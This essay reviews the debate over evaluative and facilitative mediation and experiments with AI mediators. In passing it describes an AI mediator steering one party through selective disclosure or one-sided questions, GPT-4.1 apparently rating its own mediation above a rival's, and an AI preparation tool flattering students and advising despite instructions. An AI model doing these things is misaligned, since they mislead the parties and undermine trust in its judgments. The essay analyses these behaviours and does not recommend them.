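Suppose a mediator knows that the jersey buyer's claim is worth $30 and sees the buyer about to take $10. American mediators have argued since the 1990s over whether to speak up in such cases. Some think a mediator who gives an opinion on the case is no longer neutral, while others think a realistic opinion is a large part of what people come for. Researchers have also compared how people fare when mediators give opinions, propose terms or ask the parties for ideas.

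### Riskin's grid

Leonard Riskin gave the two camps their names. In articles published in 1994 and 1996, he placed mediators on a grid with one axis from facilitative to evaluative and another, from narrow to broad, for how broadly the mediator defines the problem. A narrow mediator concentrates on the legal claim, while a broad one also considers business interests, personal relationships and the wider community. In the jersey dispute, the four kinds of mediator might do the following.

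| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | Asks each side how strong its case for the $75 is, and helps them exchange offers | Asks what lies behind the quarrel, such as the nephew's illness or the shop's reputation, and helps the parties find terms that deal with it |
| Evaluative | Predicts what a small claims court would decide, proposes a refund and urges both sides to accept it | Learns what each side needs, proposes a package such as the right jersey in return for removing the review, and urges both sides to accept it |

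Riskin's evaluative mediators assess the case and propose terms, but a mediator can do one without the other. Adri, the commercial system that sends parties settlement proposals, doesn't predict how a court would rule. Another mediator might predict the ruling and leave the parties to find their own terms.

Riskin considered all four approaches legitimate and hoped the grid would help clients choose a mediator. In *Mediating the Evaluative-Facilitative Debate*, the construction lawyer Roberts (2007) observes that clients made little use of the grid, probably because most people go to mediation too rarely to know which kind of mediator would suit them.

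In 2003 Riskin proposed replacing "evaluative" with "directive" and "facilitative" with "elicitive". He also suggested a more elaborate set of grids to track how a mediator's approach changes during a session. The new terms emphasize how strongly the mediator steers the parties. A mediator can steer without giving an opinion, for example by asking the buyer ten questions about the weaknesses of the claim and none about its strengths.

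### The argument that opinions end neutrality

The best-known attack on evaluative mediation is *"Evaluative" Mediation Is An Oxymoron*, by the law professors Kovach and Love (1996). It begins with a shipping company whose general counsel hoped to settle a multi-million dollar dispute with a union. The court-appointed mediator, a federal magistrate, urged the company to be flexible and warned it, in front of the union, that it had no chance of winning on appeal. The union then refused to compromise, and the general counsel, who thought the magistrate was wrong, left in disgust. The case went on for several more years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in lawyers' fees, but the company won outright.

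The magistrate's prediction was wrong, but Kovach and Love would object even to a correct one. They argue that a mediator's assessment "invariably favors one side", so a mediator who gives one can't remain neutral, and the other side may walk out. Parties who expect an opinion will try to win the mediator over instead of talking frankly to each other. Mediators also lack the legal standards and ethical rules that direct the evaluations of judges and arbitrators.

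Silence can favour one side too, which is a problem for the neutrality argument. If the jersey buyer underestimates the chance of winning and the mediator says nothing, the seller can benefit from the mistake. Kovach and Love can reply that the mediator didn't cause the mistake, and that mediators should encourage people to get expert advice elsewhere. Getting outside advice is practical for a shipping company, but not for someone with a $75 claim, because a lawyer would charge more than that.

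Software could make the outside advice affordable. One program could mediate, and either party could ask a separate program to estimate what a court would do. The mediator would then have no opinion to defend. But the two programs would have to be kept separate, because if the advice program passed on the buyer's questions, the mediator would learn which weaknesses the buyer was worried about.

Murray Levin, whom Roberts quotes, says that an opinion must favour one party unless it falls exactly halfway between their positions. In the lease dispute where the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay $120,000, the halfway point was $335,000. By that measure, ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 favoured the guarantor by $60,000. But if the landlord had asked for $800,000, the halfway point would have been $460,000, so a mediator who tried to look neutral by staying in the middle would reward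 whoever made the more extreme demand.

Kovach and Love also want the word "mediation" to mean the same thing everywhere, so that people know what they are agreeing to. They don't object to someone offering an evaluation under another name. They blame the courts for blurring mediation and evaluation, because courts set up mediation programmes mainly to clear their dockets, often judge them by settlement rates, and often require the mediators to be lawyers. If that history is right, evaluation spread through the courts because it helped to close cases, whether or not it also helped the parties.

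### Stulberg's criticism of the grid

Joseph Stulberg, who had argued in 1981 against holding mediators responsible for the fairness of outcomes, agreed that evaluation as Riskin described it has no place in mediation. But in *Facilitative Versus Evaluative Mediator Orientations* (1997), he wrote that Riskin had made the facilitative mediator look useless.

Stulberg's first complaint is that the grid gives no way to tell good mediation from bad. If an evaluative mediator's job is to get the parties to accept an assessment, then a mediator who bullies them into accepting it has done the job well. Objecting to this requires an idea of what mediation is for, which the grid omits by design. A developer who chose a square on the grid for an AI mediator would have the same problem, because the square describes how the mediator works but not what counts as success.

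The parties' preferences don't always settle which approach a mediator should take. If one party asks for a prediction of the court's decision and the other wants help with a conversation, the mediator has to choose. An AI mediator with a settings menu would have the same problem. If the parties picked different settings, the developer's default would determine which approach it took.

Stulberg also points out that evaluation assumes a court or arbitrator will decide the case if the parties don't settle. Pupils who mediate between classmates, or government mediators sent to a racial conflict, have no verdict to predict.

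A more tentative objection, from Stulberg, is that having both sides argue their case before an evaluator may favour men over women. Stulberg cites research on how men and women converse, but admits that the research is contestable.

Stulberg finds the grid's facilitative mediator implausible. This mediator seems to know little about the law or the industry, avoids reading the documents and never suggests anything, but people who know a subject ask better questions about it. In Stulberg's view, a facilitative mediator can study the file, tell a party in private that a proposal won't work, and put forward ideas. If the mediator suggests that the seller send the buyer the correct jersey and both parties like the idea, they have chosen it freely, even though neither of them thought of it.

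For Stulberg, then, the important difference is between offering an idea and telling the parties how their dispute ought to end. This distinction is more useful than a ban on suggestions, but it can be hard to apply, because a question like "Have you considered $45?" could be either. A mediator who keeps returning to $45 after a refusal, instead of moving on, has probably decided that the case should settle there.

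### The evaluators' answer

Roberts replies from experience of complex commercial disputes, where the main obstacle to a settlement is often that one or both sides have an unrealistic view of what the claim is worth. They have heard from their own lawyers, who are on their side, and from their opponents, whom they don't believe. A mediator with no stake in the result can give them an opinion they will take seriously. For Roberts, a mediation succeeds if it gives decision-makers information they can use to reconsider their positions, even if they don't settle and go to court.

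Roberts uses the word "neutral" somewhat differently from Kovach and Love. Roberts means that the mediator has no interest in who wins. Kovach and Love also want the mediator's words not to help one side against the other. A weather forecaster is neutral between farmers and holidaymakers in Roberts's sense, even though a forecast of rain pleases only the farmers. The magistrate in Florida may have been neutral in this sense too, but that did not reassure the shipping company.

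Roberts also argues that every mediator evaluates. Mediators have to decide which issue to discuss first and how long to spend on it, and even their facial expressions can reveal a judgment. According to Roberts, Kovach and Love later conceded that some evaluation is unavoidable. This is a fair argument against banning all evaluation, but a mediator can set the agenda without predicting the verdict.

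Roberts relies on two checks against bad or biased evaluations. The parties can leave, and a mediator who does poor work will lose business as word gets around. The second check is weak for ordinary people because, as Roberts says when discussing the grid, they don't go to mediation often enough to know what they need. Insurers and law firms do, so they will tend to recommend mediators who suit them. The companies in Roberts's cases also have lawyers who can challenge a doubtful prediction, while the jersey buyer would probably have nobody to ask.

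Robert Baruch Bush, whose work Roberts draws on, offered two explanations for the demand for evaluation. Clients may have learned that they want predictions and help closing a deal. Or arbitration may have become so much like litigation that businesses turned to evaluative mediators for the cheap, informal opinion that arbitrators used to provide. If the second explanation is right, evaluative mediation is a different service, and Bush thought it inappropriate to hold both kinds of mediator to the same standards of training and ethics.

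### What 47 studies found

The American Bar Association's dispute resolution section set up a task force to find out which mediation techniques work. Its members examined 91 articles and reports and kept 47 that measured the effects of mediators' actions (Wissler, 2017, *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*). The studies spanned four decades and included civil lawsuits, divorces, union negotiations and five simulations. All of them examined in-person sessions.

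No technique had the same effect in every study. The table shows how many studies found each kind of effect, based on Wissler's lists. A study with mixed results appears in more than one column. "Settlement" includes related outcomes, such as whether the parties filed more court motions afterwards. "Views" covers what disputants thought of the mediation and how they got on with each other.

| What the mediator did | Settlement: worse | No effect | Better | Views: worse | No effect | Better |
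|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the parties | 5 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Recommended a particular settlement | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Suggested possible options | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Gave an evaluation or opinion | 1 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Asked for the parties' own solutions | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Pressuring the parties has the worst record. It is sometimes associated with more settlements, but people who felt pressed or criticised tended to think less of the mediator, the process and the result. Opinions and recommendations were rarely associated with fewer settlements, but they often made no difference, and disputants' reactions to them were mixed. Asking the parties for solutions is the only technique in the table with no negative results.

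That last finding rests on only five studies of settlement and three of people's views, and two of those three come from Maryland's courts. The task force's conclusion therefore already draws heavily on the Maryland findings, so they can't independently confirm it. Counting studies also gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, as Wissler acknowledges.

Some individual studies are more informative than the totals. When mediators in four courts told the parties what they thought a case was worth, the likelihood of settlement rose in one court, fell in another, and didn't change in the other two. In a study of employment complaints that had settled, complainants seemed to rate purely evaluative mediators lower than purely facilitative ones on every question, while the parties they had complained about mostly rated the two alike. The differences were at most nine percentage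 points, and the researchers reported no significance tests.

In one of Wissler's own studies, of general civil cases, settlement was more likely when mediators either evaluated the merits or recommended a particular settlement. When they recommended a settlement, people considered the process less fair and felt more pressure to settle. When they evaluated the merits, people considered the process fairer and felt no extra pressure. People can think through a reasoned assessment, but they can do little with a bare figure except accept or refuse it. This is only one study, but it should interest the makers of systems like Adri, which recommend terms without assessing the case.

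Lawyers generally liked evaluation or were indifferent to it. They were especially positive about early neutral evaluation, a process in which the parties expect an expert's assessment. This supports Roberts's claim that there is a demand for opinions, but much of that demand may come from the lawyers, since their clients had more mixed reactions.

Disclosure may also matter. In James Wall and colleagues' study of civil cases, evaluative mediators had their highest settlement rate when they announced at the start that they would evaluate and then did so. An AI mediator could easily do the same.

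### What observers saw in Maryland

Most studies of mediators rely on what people remember of a session, but the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts had researchers sit in on 116 small claims and landlord-tenant cases with 269 participants. One observer classified what the mediator said and did, and another did the same for the participants. The observers had trained until they agreed at least 80% of the time. About 200 participants answered questions right after the session. Researchers made follow-up calls four months later on average and checked court records after a year. Fifty-seven cases ended in agreement.

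The researchers grouped together mediator behaviours that tended to occur together. "Eliciting" meant asking participants for solutions, summarising their ideas and asking what they thought of them. "Offering opinions and solutions" meant that mediators gave their own views and promoted their own ideas. Most mediators did some of both, so the study compares how much they used each approach.

Eliciting was the only approach associated with more agreements. When mediators used it more, participants were also more likely to say that they had listened to each other, that they had controlled the outcome together, and that the other person had apologised or taken responsibility. They were less likely to feel that the mediator had pressured them and, over the following year, less likely to return to court to enforce the result.

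Offering opinions and solutions had no statistically significant effect on agreement or on what participants said that day. Months later, however, participants whose mediators had done more of it were less satisfied with the outcome, less likely to say it was working and less likely to recommend the process. The measure of mediators' behavior used for these later results added legal assessments. It also gave mediators higher scores if they asked participants for fewer solutions, so the poor results may come partly from that lack of asking.

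The link between eliciting and agreement has a more serious weakness, because some of the association may run from agreement to eliciting. The largest component of the eliciting measure was summarising solutions, which the researchers defined to include summarising agreements the participants had already made, and even handing them a written agreement. A session that was about to settle would therefore score higher on eliciting. The lower rate of enforcement actions may partly reflect this too. The findings about how people felt are less open to this objection, because the researchers adjusted them for whether the case had settled.

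Local differences could also matter. Agreement rates ranged from 63% in Baltimore City to 46% in Calvert County, and were lower in the two counties with fewer cases. The counties used mediators from different organisations, so mediators' habits may have varied along with the kinds of dispute they saw.

In a companion study of custody mediation in Maryland, which Wissler summarises, eliciting was again associated with more settlements, and more of these cases ended in a consent order, which is an agreement the court approves. With eliciting, parents were also more likely to say they had listened to each other and could make decisions about their children together. Six months later, though, eliciting made no difference to what parents reported.

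Giving opinions did less harm in the custody study. Mediators who offered more opinions, solutions and legal assessments had neither more nor fewer settlements, and parents' views were no worse, either immediately or after six months. What the researchers called "directing" included taking one parent's side, criticising one parent and telling parents how to behave. It also had no effect on settlement, but parents felt the mediator treated them with less respect, and they filed more hostile court motions afterwards.

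This result suggests that taking sides may do more harm than having an opinion. It also gives little support to Kovach and Love's expectation that evaluation leads to standard, court-like outcomes. Custody agreements were no less tailored to the family when mediators offered more opinions, and no more tailored when they did more eliciting. But neither study directly tests the claim about neutrality. Testing it would require comparing the party an opinion favoured with the party it didn't, because an average over both could hide one party's anger if the other was relieved.

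The researchers in the small claims study advise the court to encourage eliciting and discourage mediators from offering opinions. They arrived at this advice by comparing their findings with the programme's goals, which include helping people develop their own solutions and understand each other. A court that cared only about settlement would have less reason to discourage opinions, because the opinions had no significant effect on the number of agreements.

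### Talking to each side alone

The Maryland study also measured time spent in caucus, where mediators meet each side separately and often give their frankest opinions. Time in caucus had no significant effect on whether the parties reached an agreement. But parties who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had controlled the outcome, pressured them and kept issues from coming out. They were also less satisfied with the result and more likely to return to court within a year to enforce it.

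Across the task force's studies, caucuses were generally associated with more settlements in union negotiations and made no difference elsewhere. Meetings before the mediation increased settlements and reduced later conflict when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or made things worse when mediators used them to get the parties to accept proposals.

These results are a warning for AI mediators that talk to each side separately, as Adri does. But the Maryland sessions were mostly joint: participants spent an average of 8% of the time in caucus, and none spent more than 71%. A caucus in the middle of a joint session can make people wonder what the other side is saying about them. People who never meet may not wonder about this, or may wonder about it the whole time.

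### Why these findings don't prove cause

Wissler explains that researchers can't conclude that a technique caused a result until they have ruled out other explanations, which is hard in mediation because mediators adapt to the parties. In a study of community mediation, sessions in which mediators applied more pressure ended in settlement less often. The researchers suspected that stubborn parties were responsible for both, because mediators press them harder and they are less likely to settle.

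The same problem can make a technique look better than it is. In one study of employment cases, settlement was more likely when the mediator made a confidential proposal to both sides, much as Adri does. The study covered a single mediator, who made such proposals in 90% of cases. She made none when she thought the parties were close enough to settle on their own or too far apart for a proposal to help. If many of the cases without a proposal were of the second kind, the cases with one would have settled more often even if her proposals had no effect.

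A technique may also work in some disputes and fail in others. One study, covering many kinds of dispute, found that suggesting compromises or a particular settlement was associated with more settlements when hostility was high and fewer when it was low. A study of labour disputes found the opposite for suggesting solutions. A developer who read only one of these studies might program an AI mediator to propose terms when people get angry or to hold back, depending on which one they read.

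Simulations give researchers more control. In a simulated sales negotiation, people did better overall when the mediator proposed a point of agreement. But they would have received nothing without a deal within about an hour, so they had a strong reason to accept any reasonable suggestion. In a simulated labour dispute, a mediator who suggested a compromise did no better overall than one who taught the parties to paraphrase each other or one who gave them a short break.

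The best evidence would come from randomly assigning real disputes to mediators who do or don't give opinions, with everything else the same. Wissler doubts that human mediators could follow such a script whatever the parties said and still mediate properly. An AI mediator could come closer, because a developer could allow one version to give opinions, forbid another to, and assign disputes between them at random. The conversations would still develop differently, but the parties' stubbornness would no longer determine which kind of mediator they got.

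### What a rule about opinions leaves open

Even with perfect evidence about techniques, a developer would have to decide what an AI mediator should aim for, because the same opinion can help people make an informed choice, move them towards a fair result or get them to settle.

In the jersey dispute, the room for a deal depends on whom the mediator tells about the buyer's true chance of winning in court. The buyer has an 80% chance of recovering $75, at a cost of $30, but thinks the chance is only 50%. Suppose the seller thinks it is 20%. Ignoring the seller's own costs, the seller would pay up to $15 to avoid the claim, but would pay up to $60 if told the true chance.

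| Who hears the true estimate | Least the buyer would accept | Most the seller would pay | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $7.50 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Buyer only | $30 | $15 | None |
| Seller only | $7.50 | $60 | $52.50 |
| Both | $30 | $60 | $30 |

A mediator that serves the parties' own choices would offer the estimate to both of them and explain how uncertain it is. If the buyer still preferred to take $10 and forget about the jersey, the mediator would write that down. A mediator that aims for a fair outcome would also tell them both, but would argue against the $10 and might refuse to draft the agreement. A mediator that aims only for settlement would do best to tell the seller alone. It would say nothing false, and the seller would probably offer more. But the buyer might happily accept $20 for a claim worth $30.

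Forbidding opinions wouldn't remove this difference. The settlement-seeking mediator could ask the seller, "What would you do if the buyer had saved a copy of the listing?" and not ask the buyer a similar question. The seller would start to worry even though the mediator had offered no view on the merits. The Maryland researchers recognised that questions can steer people, and classified questions that suggest a solution separately from those that ask for one.

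Requiring the mediator to tell both sides the same thing would help more, but the mediator could still choose when to speak. When neither party knows the true estimate, they can already settle for between $7.50 and $15, so a mediator whose only goal is a settlement has no reason to mention the estimate. It might give its opinions only when a dispute is stuck. A developer could test for this by running the same dispute twice, once with evidence favouring the buyer and once with evidence favouring the seller, and comparing what the mediator tells each party and when.

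## What AI mediators have done in experiments

Most experiments so far have compared an AI mediator with an untrained person or with no mediator, rather than comparing the deals produced by two versions of the mediator with different targets. Each experiment needs a measure of success, such as agreements, points, observers' approval or people's endorsement of a text. A mediator that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

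### An AI mediator in a live dispute

Hale and Gratch published the most direct test in September 2026. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the jersey seller. Of these, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had another crowd worker as their mediator, and 59 had none.

Hale and Gratch had GPT-4o play the buyer in every dispute to produce more disputes that needed a mediator. In the earlier KODIS disputes, talks typically failed when the seller answered an angry buyer with more anger, but many human buyers never got angry. The mediator could speak after every message. Once the two sides had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away.

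| Mediator | Agreements | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The group with the AI mediator had the fewest impasses, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = .53). The results are compatible with the AI mediator lowering the impasse rate by as much as about 25 percentage points or raising it by as much as about 11, compared with no mediator. Researchers would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points.

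The artificial buyer also makes the rates hard to apply elsewhere. More than half of the unmediated disputes here ended in impasse, compared with about one in five of the original KODIS disputes, even though walking away earned people $0.70 in the original sessions and nothing in these. GPT-4o had no money at stake and caused some of the impasses by walking away. A mediator that works well with GPT-4o playing an angry customer might work less well with a person. Hale and Gratch consider the artificial buyer the study's main limitation.

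The rates also can't show whether the sellers who signed got reasonable terms.

### Calmer messages

The clearest result is that sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages. GPT-4.1 rated how much anger, fear, sadness and other emotions each message expressed, on a scale where all the ratings, including one for neutral, added up to one. For example, it gave "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" 0.9 for anger. Hale and Gratch compared what sellers wrote directly before and after each mediator's message, and found that average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator but did not fall significantly with human mediators.

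To check whether people simply cool down after an outburst, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those points either, so the AI mediator's messages probably had an effect. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI mediator, but the evidence that it rose more than in the other groups was weak (p = .11).

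GPT-4.1's emotion ratings are a weakness of the experiment. When 255 people rated the emotions in 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03). Anger and fear accounted for most of the AI mediator's advantage, so part of that advantage depends on fear ratings that human readers did not share. The anger result is more believable, but on its own it fell just short of statistical significance.

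Sellers who write calmer messages don't necessarily feel calmer, since someone who has just been shouting about a false review may write more evenly when a mediator asks a practical question about return postage. A debrief afterwards also told the sellers which of the other participants had been AI. McLaughlin (2026), in *AI and Mediation*, reports that AI-written empathy makes people feel heard, but much less so once they know that a machine wrote it. An AI mediator that tells the parties it is an AI might therefore have a smaller effect.

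### Trades and points

The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human novices. In one deadlock it offered two packages. The buyer could apologise briefly in return for 20% store credit and the removal or updating of the seller's review, or could return the jersey for a full refund, with both sides posting neutral updates. A human mediator told the parties that they "will have to make some compromises" but did not propose specific terms.

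The AI mediator sent only slightly more messages per dispute than the human mediators (7.1 against 6.2), but it did more in each one. A language model classified the messages by the kinds of move they contained, such as asking for evidence or suggesting a change to an offer. It found an average of about three kinds in each of the AI mediator's messages and only one in each of the human mediators'.

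Hale and Gratch also tested whether these suggestions led to better deals when the parties had room to trade. They measured that room, called integrative potential, by comparing how the two sides had divided their 100 points. It is zero when the two sides have identical priorities and one when they care about entirely different issues. For a seller with the average weights, it is about 0.08. For a seller who cared only about removing the buyer's review, it would be about 0.77, because the buyer would lose few points by giving up the review and could win everything else.

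As integrative potential rose, disputes mediated by the AI produced more joint points relative to those mediated by humans, but the effect was marginal (p = .056). It was significant for the sellers' points alone (p = .04) but not for the buyers' (p = .16). The analysis left out unmediated disputes, so it can't show that the AI mediator found more joint gains than the parties would have found by themselves.

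The scoring creates a further problem, because an impasse counted as zero points for both sides. If every agreement had been worth the same 120 joint points, the AI mediator's group would still have averaged 63 points per dispute and the human mediators' group 50, because the AI mediator's group had fewer impasses. If each party had instead received 23 points for walking away, as in the original KODIS sessions, the gap would shrink from 13 points to 8. So in disputes with room to trade, the AI mediator could have scored well by getting more agreements, without finding better trades.

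The experiment also made the mediator's job easier by showing both the AI and the human mediators how each side had divided its points, which mediators normally have to find out for themselves. Given this information, a model only has to notice that the refund matters most to one side and the review to the other, and then write a proposal. Hale and Gratch's results show that GPT-5 does this well, but not that it could get an angry seller to reveal those priorities or notice if a stated priority was false.

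The human mediators had the same information and earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, so they had good reason to propose trades. They rarely did, perhaps because they were new to the task and had to type their messages while the parties argued.

Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation, because their AI mediator often proposed solutions. Riskin's later word "directive" fits better, since they counted proposals, not opinions about who was right. Their instructions also encouraged proposals by asking mediators to help the parties reach deals that were good for both sides. Bergen and Kraus provide better evidence of a natural lean, because their system gave advice about chores despite instructions not to offer solutions.

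### What observers preferred

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reported two earlier studies of the jersey dispute. In the first, GPT-4 read 1,782 KODIS conversations between people and rated the need for a mediator at each exchange. On a scale from one to ten, the ratings averaged 5.5 for conversations that ended in impasse and 3.2 for those that ended in agreement. They were also higher when the participants had reported more frustration.

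The researchers then compared GPT-4's messages with those of human novices, who read finished disputes and chose where to step in. Another 106 people each read one dispute up to that point, without knowing which message came from the AI. Of these, 71 thought the AI's intervention would be more effective and 35 chose the human's. The group also rated the AI higher for its timing, its reasons and its chance of helping the parties agree.

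The novices and the AI weren't competing on quite the same task. The researchers paid novices an extra 50 cents whenever they intervened in a dispute that later failed to settle or stayed out of one that later settled. The bonus rewarded accurate forecasts, but the observers also judged the messages. A novice who correctly predicted that a dispute would fail and typed "please calm down" would have earned the bonus, but the observers would probably have voted for the AI.

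The study judged GPT-4's messages by the approval of observers who had no stake in the disputes. An observer may admire a balanced message that asks the seller to consider a refund, while the seller, who would have to pay it, may find it irritating. The parties had finished arguing before GPT-4 wrote anything, so the study can't show how they would have responded.

In the second study, a buyer, a seller and a novice mediator, all human, took part in each of 98 live disputes. When the mediator spoke at least once, 81% of disputes settled, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent, and the difference was not significant. The mediators nonetheless rated their own performance more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

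Hale and colleagues then removed the mediators' messages and asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The parties also tended to feel better about the result, the process and each other when the timing was similar.

This doesn't necessarily mean copying the model would make someone a better mediator. When a dispute goes smoothly, the novice and the model may both stay silent, and the researchers' measure counts them as identical. They have many more chances to differ in a long, bitter argument. Novices with easy disputes could therefore seem to imitate the model well.

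A second comparison avoids part of this problem by leaving out disputes in which the novice never spoke. Impasses were significantly rarer when the novice and the model stepped in for the same kind of reason, such as a misunderstanding or a deadlock. This somewhat strengthens the case for the model's judgment, but it may also have been difficult to tell what had gone wrong in the harder disputes.

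### Simulated parties and a score for consensus

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied negotiations among several parties instead of two. It used six teaching exercises from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. It played them as accommodating in some runs, as avoiding conflict or competing in others, and with no set style in the rest.

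The researchers compared two AI mediators with no mediator. The generic one used two simple prompts to decide when to speak and what to say. The "socially intelligent" one looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, reasoning errors and communication failures, then drafted three responses and chose the most promising. The table shows how much consensus rose, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten, with GPT-4.1 as the mediator. Each figure is an average over 30 simulated negotiations.

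| Parties' behaviour | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more elaborate mediator helped most when the parties were competing. When they were avoiding conflict, consensus rose more without a mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already developing. A mediator that is good at breaking deadlocks may therefore need instructions on when not to intervene.

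The "consensus" score here measures more than agreement on the terms. GPT-4.1 inferred each party's position from its messages and scored every pair of parties on five criteria: shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, acceptance of the proposed terms, a cooperative tone and a similar way of making decisions. Two companies could therefore raise their score by becoming friendlier without settling the price of the drug.

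The score also doesn't measure who gives way. Each simulated party started with a ranking of the options, so the researchers could have checked how highly each party had ranked the final terms, but their measures don't include this. A party that dropped all its demands would raise consensus. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, accommodating parties similarly settled readily but came away less satisfied.

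Liu and colleagues tried to measure the quality of mediation separately. GPT-4.1 rated from one to five how well each intervention dealt with the problem in the conversation. These ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with whether consensus on the topic rose faster over the next five turns. The researchers offer two explanations. Competing parties may reject even good suggestions, and a good mediator sometimes has to bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which temporarily lowers consensus.

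If the second explanation is right, a developer who rewarded quick gains in consensus would train an AI mediator to avoid awkward questions, such as whether the insurer can afford the contract. But the explanation is untested, and one of the two measures may simply be poor. GPT-4.1 served as both judge and mediator. In one scenario, it rated its own mediation 4.8 out of 5 and o4-mini's 3.9, although o4-mini had raised consensus slightly more. GPT-4.1 may have favoured its own mediation, but human raters broadly agreed with its ratings once the researchers had grouped the scores into low, medium and high.

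### The Habermas Machine

The largest experiments are older and concern opinions rather than claims. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, which writes group statements, on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of about five.

The system predicts how each person would rank its drafts, then uses those rankings as votes to choose one. Suppose statement A supports letting 16-year-olds vote, B supports it only for local elections, and C opposes it. Of five people, two are predicted to rank the statements A, B, C, two to rank them C, B, A, and one to put B first. B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. The voting rule also prevents two nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

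*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers participants' preferences instead of asking for them directly. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves, but the machine uses its predictions to choose which ones they see. If the model wrongly predicts that everyone will dislike a statement, nobody sees it.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues randomly picked one member from each of 75 groups, trained them to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer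 and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The human mediators could not revise their statements after criticism, so the result applies only to first drafts.

The groups also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But Tessler and colleagues found a similar shift when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the procedure may matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the text.

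People with minority opinions made up 29% of their groups on average, and the mediator's first drafts gave their views a weight of 0.29. The drafts revised after criticism raised this to 0.36. Yet participants' own opinions shifted towards the majority overall during the discussion. Someone who thinks a mediator should protect the parties' choices could see this shift as people learning from each other or as gentle pressure to conform, and the figures are consistent with both.

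The system aims for statements that participants will endorse. In a later analysis, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so aiming directly for endorsement worked. Rankings also limit exaggeration, because a participant can put a statement last but can't claim to dislike it far more than anyone else does.

Critics doubt that consensus is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out together, and that Habermas never proposed steering deliberation towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support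 the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the experiments, who wrote to the machine in private, missed the chance to build relationships face to face.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't agree with everything in it. They also see the voting rule as an advantage, because anyone can inspect it and change it to give minorities more weight. That answers only part of Palomo Hernández's point, since changing the rule doesn't change which statements the first model writes.

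*Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system in which AI agents represent the users. The agents add their own statements when an important position seems to be missing, then rank all the candidate statements. The statement most agreeable to the agents wins. If an agent gets its user's views wrong, the system can report a consensus that the user would reject.

None of this shows that the Habermas Machine could settle the jersey dispute, where the buyer and seller have to decide who keeps the $75. Tessler and colleagues mention contract negotiation and conflict resolution as possible uses, but their experiments didn't include either.

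### Trained mediators and real disputes

McLaughlin told a panel at UNCITRAL in March 2026 that no study had yet compared AI with a trained, professional mediator on any task. One study McLaughlin reviewed, by Tan and colleagues, found that GPT-4o's messages were at least as good as people's in 84% of comparisons, but those people were annotators with varying knowledge of law, not mediators.

Three months later, Bergen and Kraus published a comparison with professional mediators that covered only the preparation stage. Students who prepared with the AI and students who prepared with a professional both came away with more trust in the mediator and more confidence in a good outcome. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand their roommates. Bergen and Kraus call the results broadly comparable, but with so few students, a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

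The study measured how ready students felt and did not have them negotiate. Feeling ready can even be a bad sign. Students who used the AI felt better prepared to stay true to their principles, which could help someone who tends to give in but make a stubborn roommate harder to deal with.

The study also showed how hard it is to enforce a target one message at a time. A second model checked every reply before the student saw it. In the first version, it rejected only 2.6% of replies, even though the system flattered students far more than the professionals did. Each compliment was harmless on its own. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for both models, the checker rejected 22.2% of replies.

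AI is already used in real mediations, but in a smaller role. McLaughlin describes MAIA, a tool from the Singapore International Mediation Centre that prepares timelines, tables of the parties' positions and first drafts of settlement agreements. Professionals check its work, and it doesn't intervene in sessions, so its record can't show how well an AI would deal with the parties directly.

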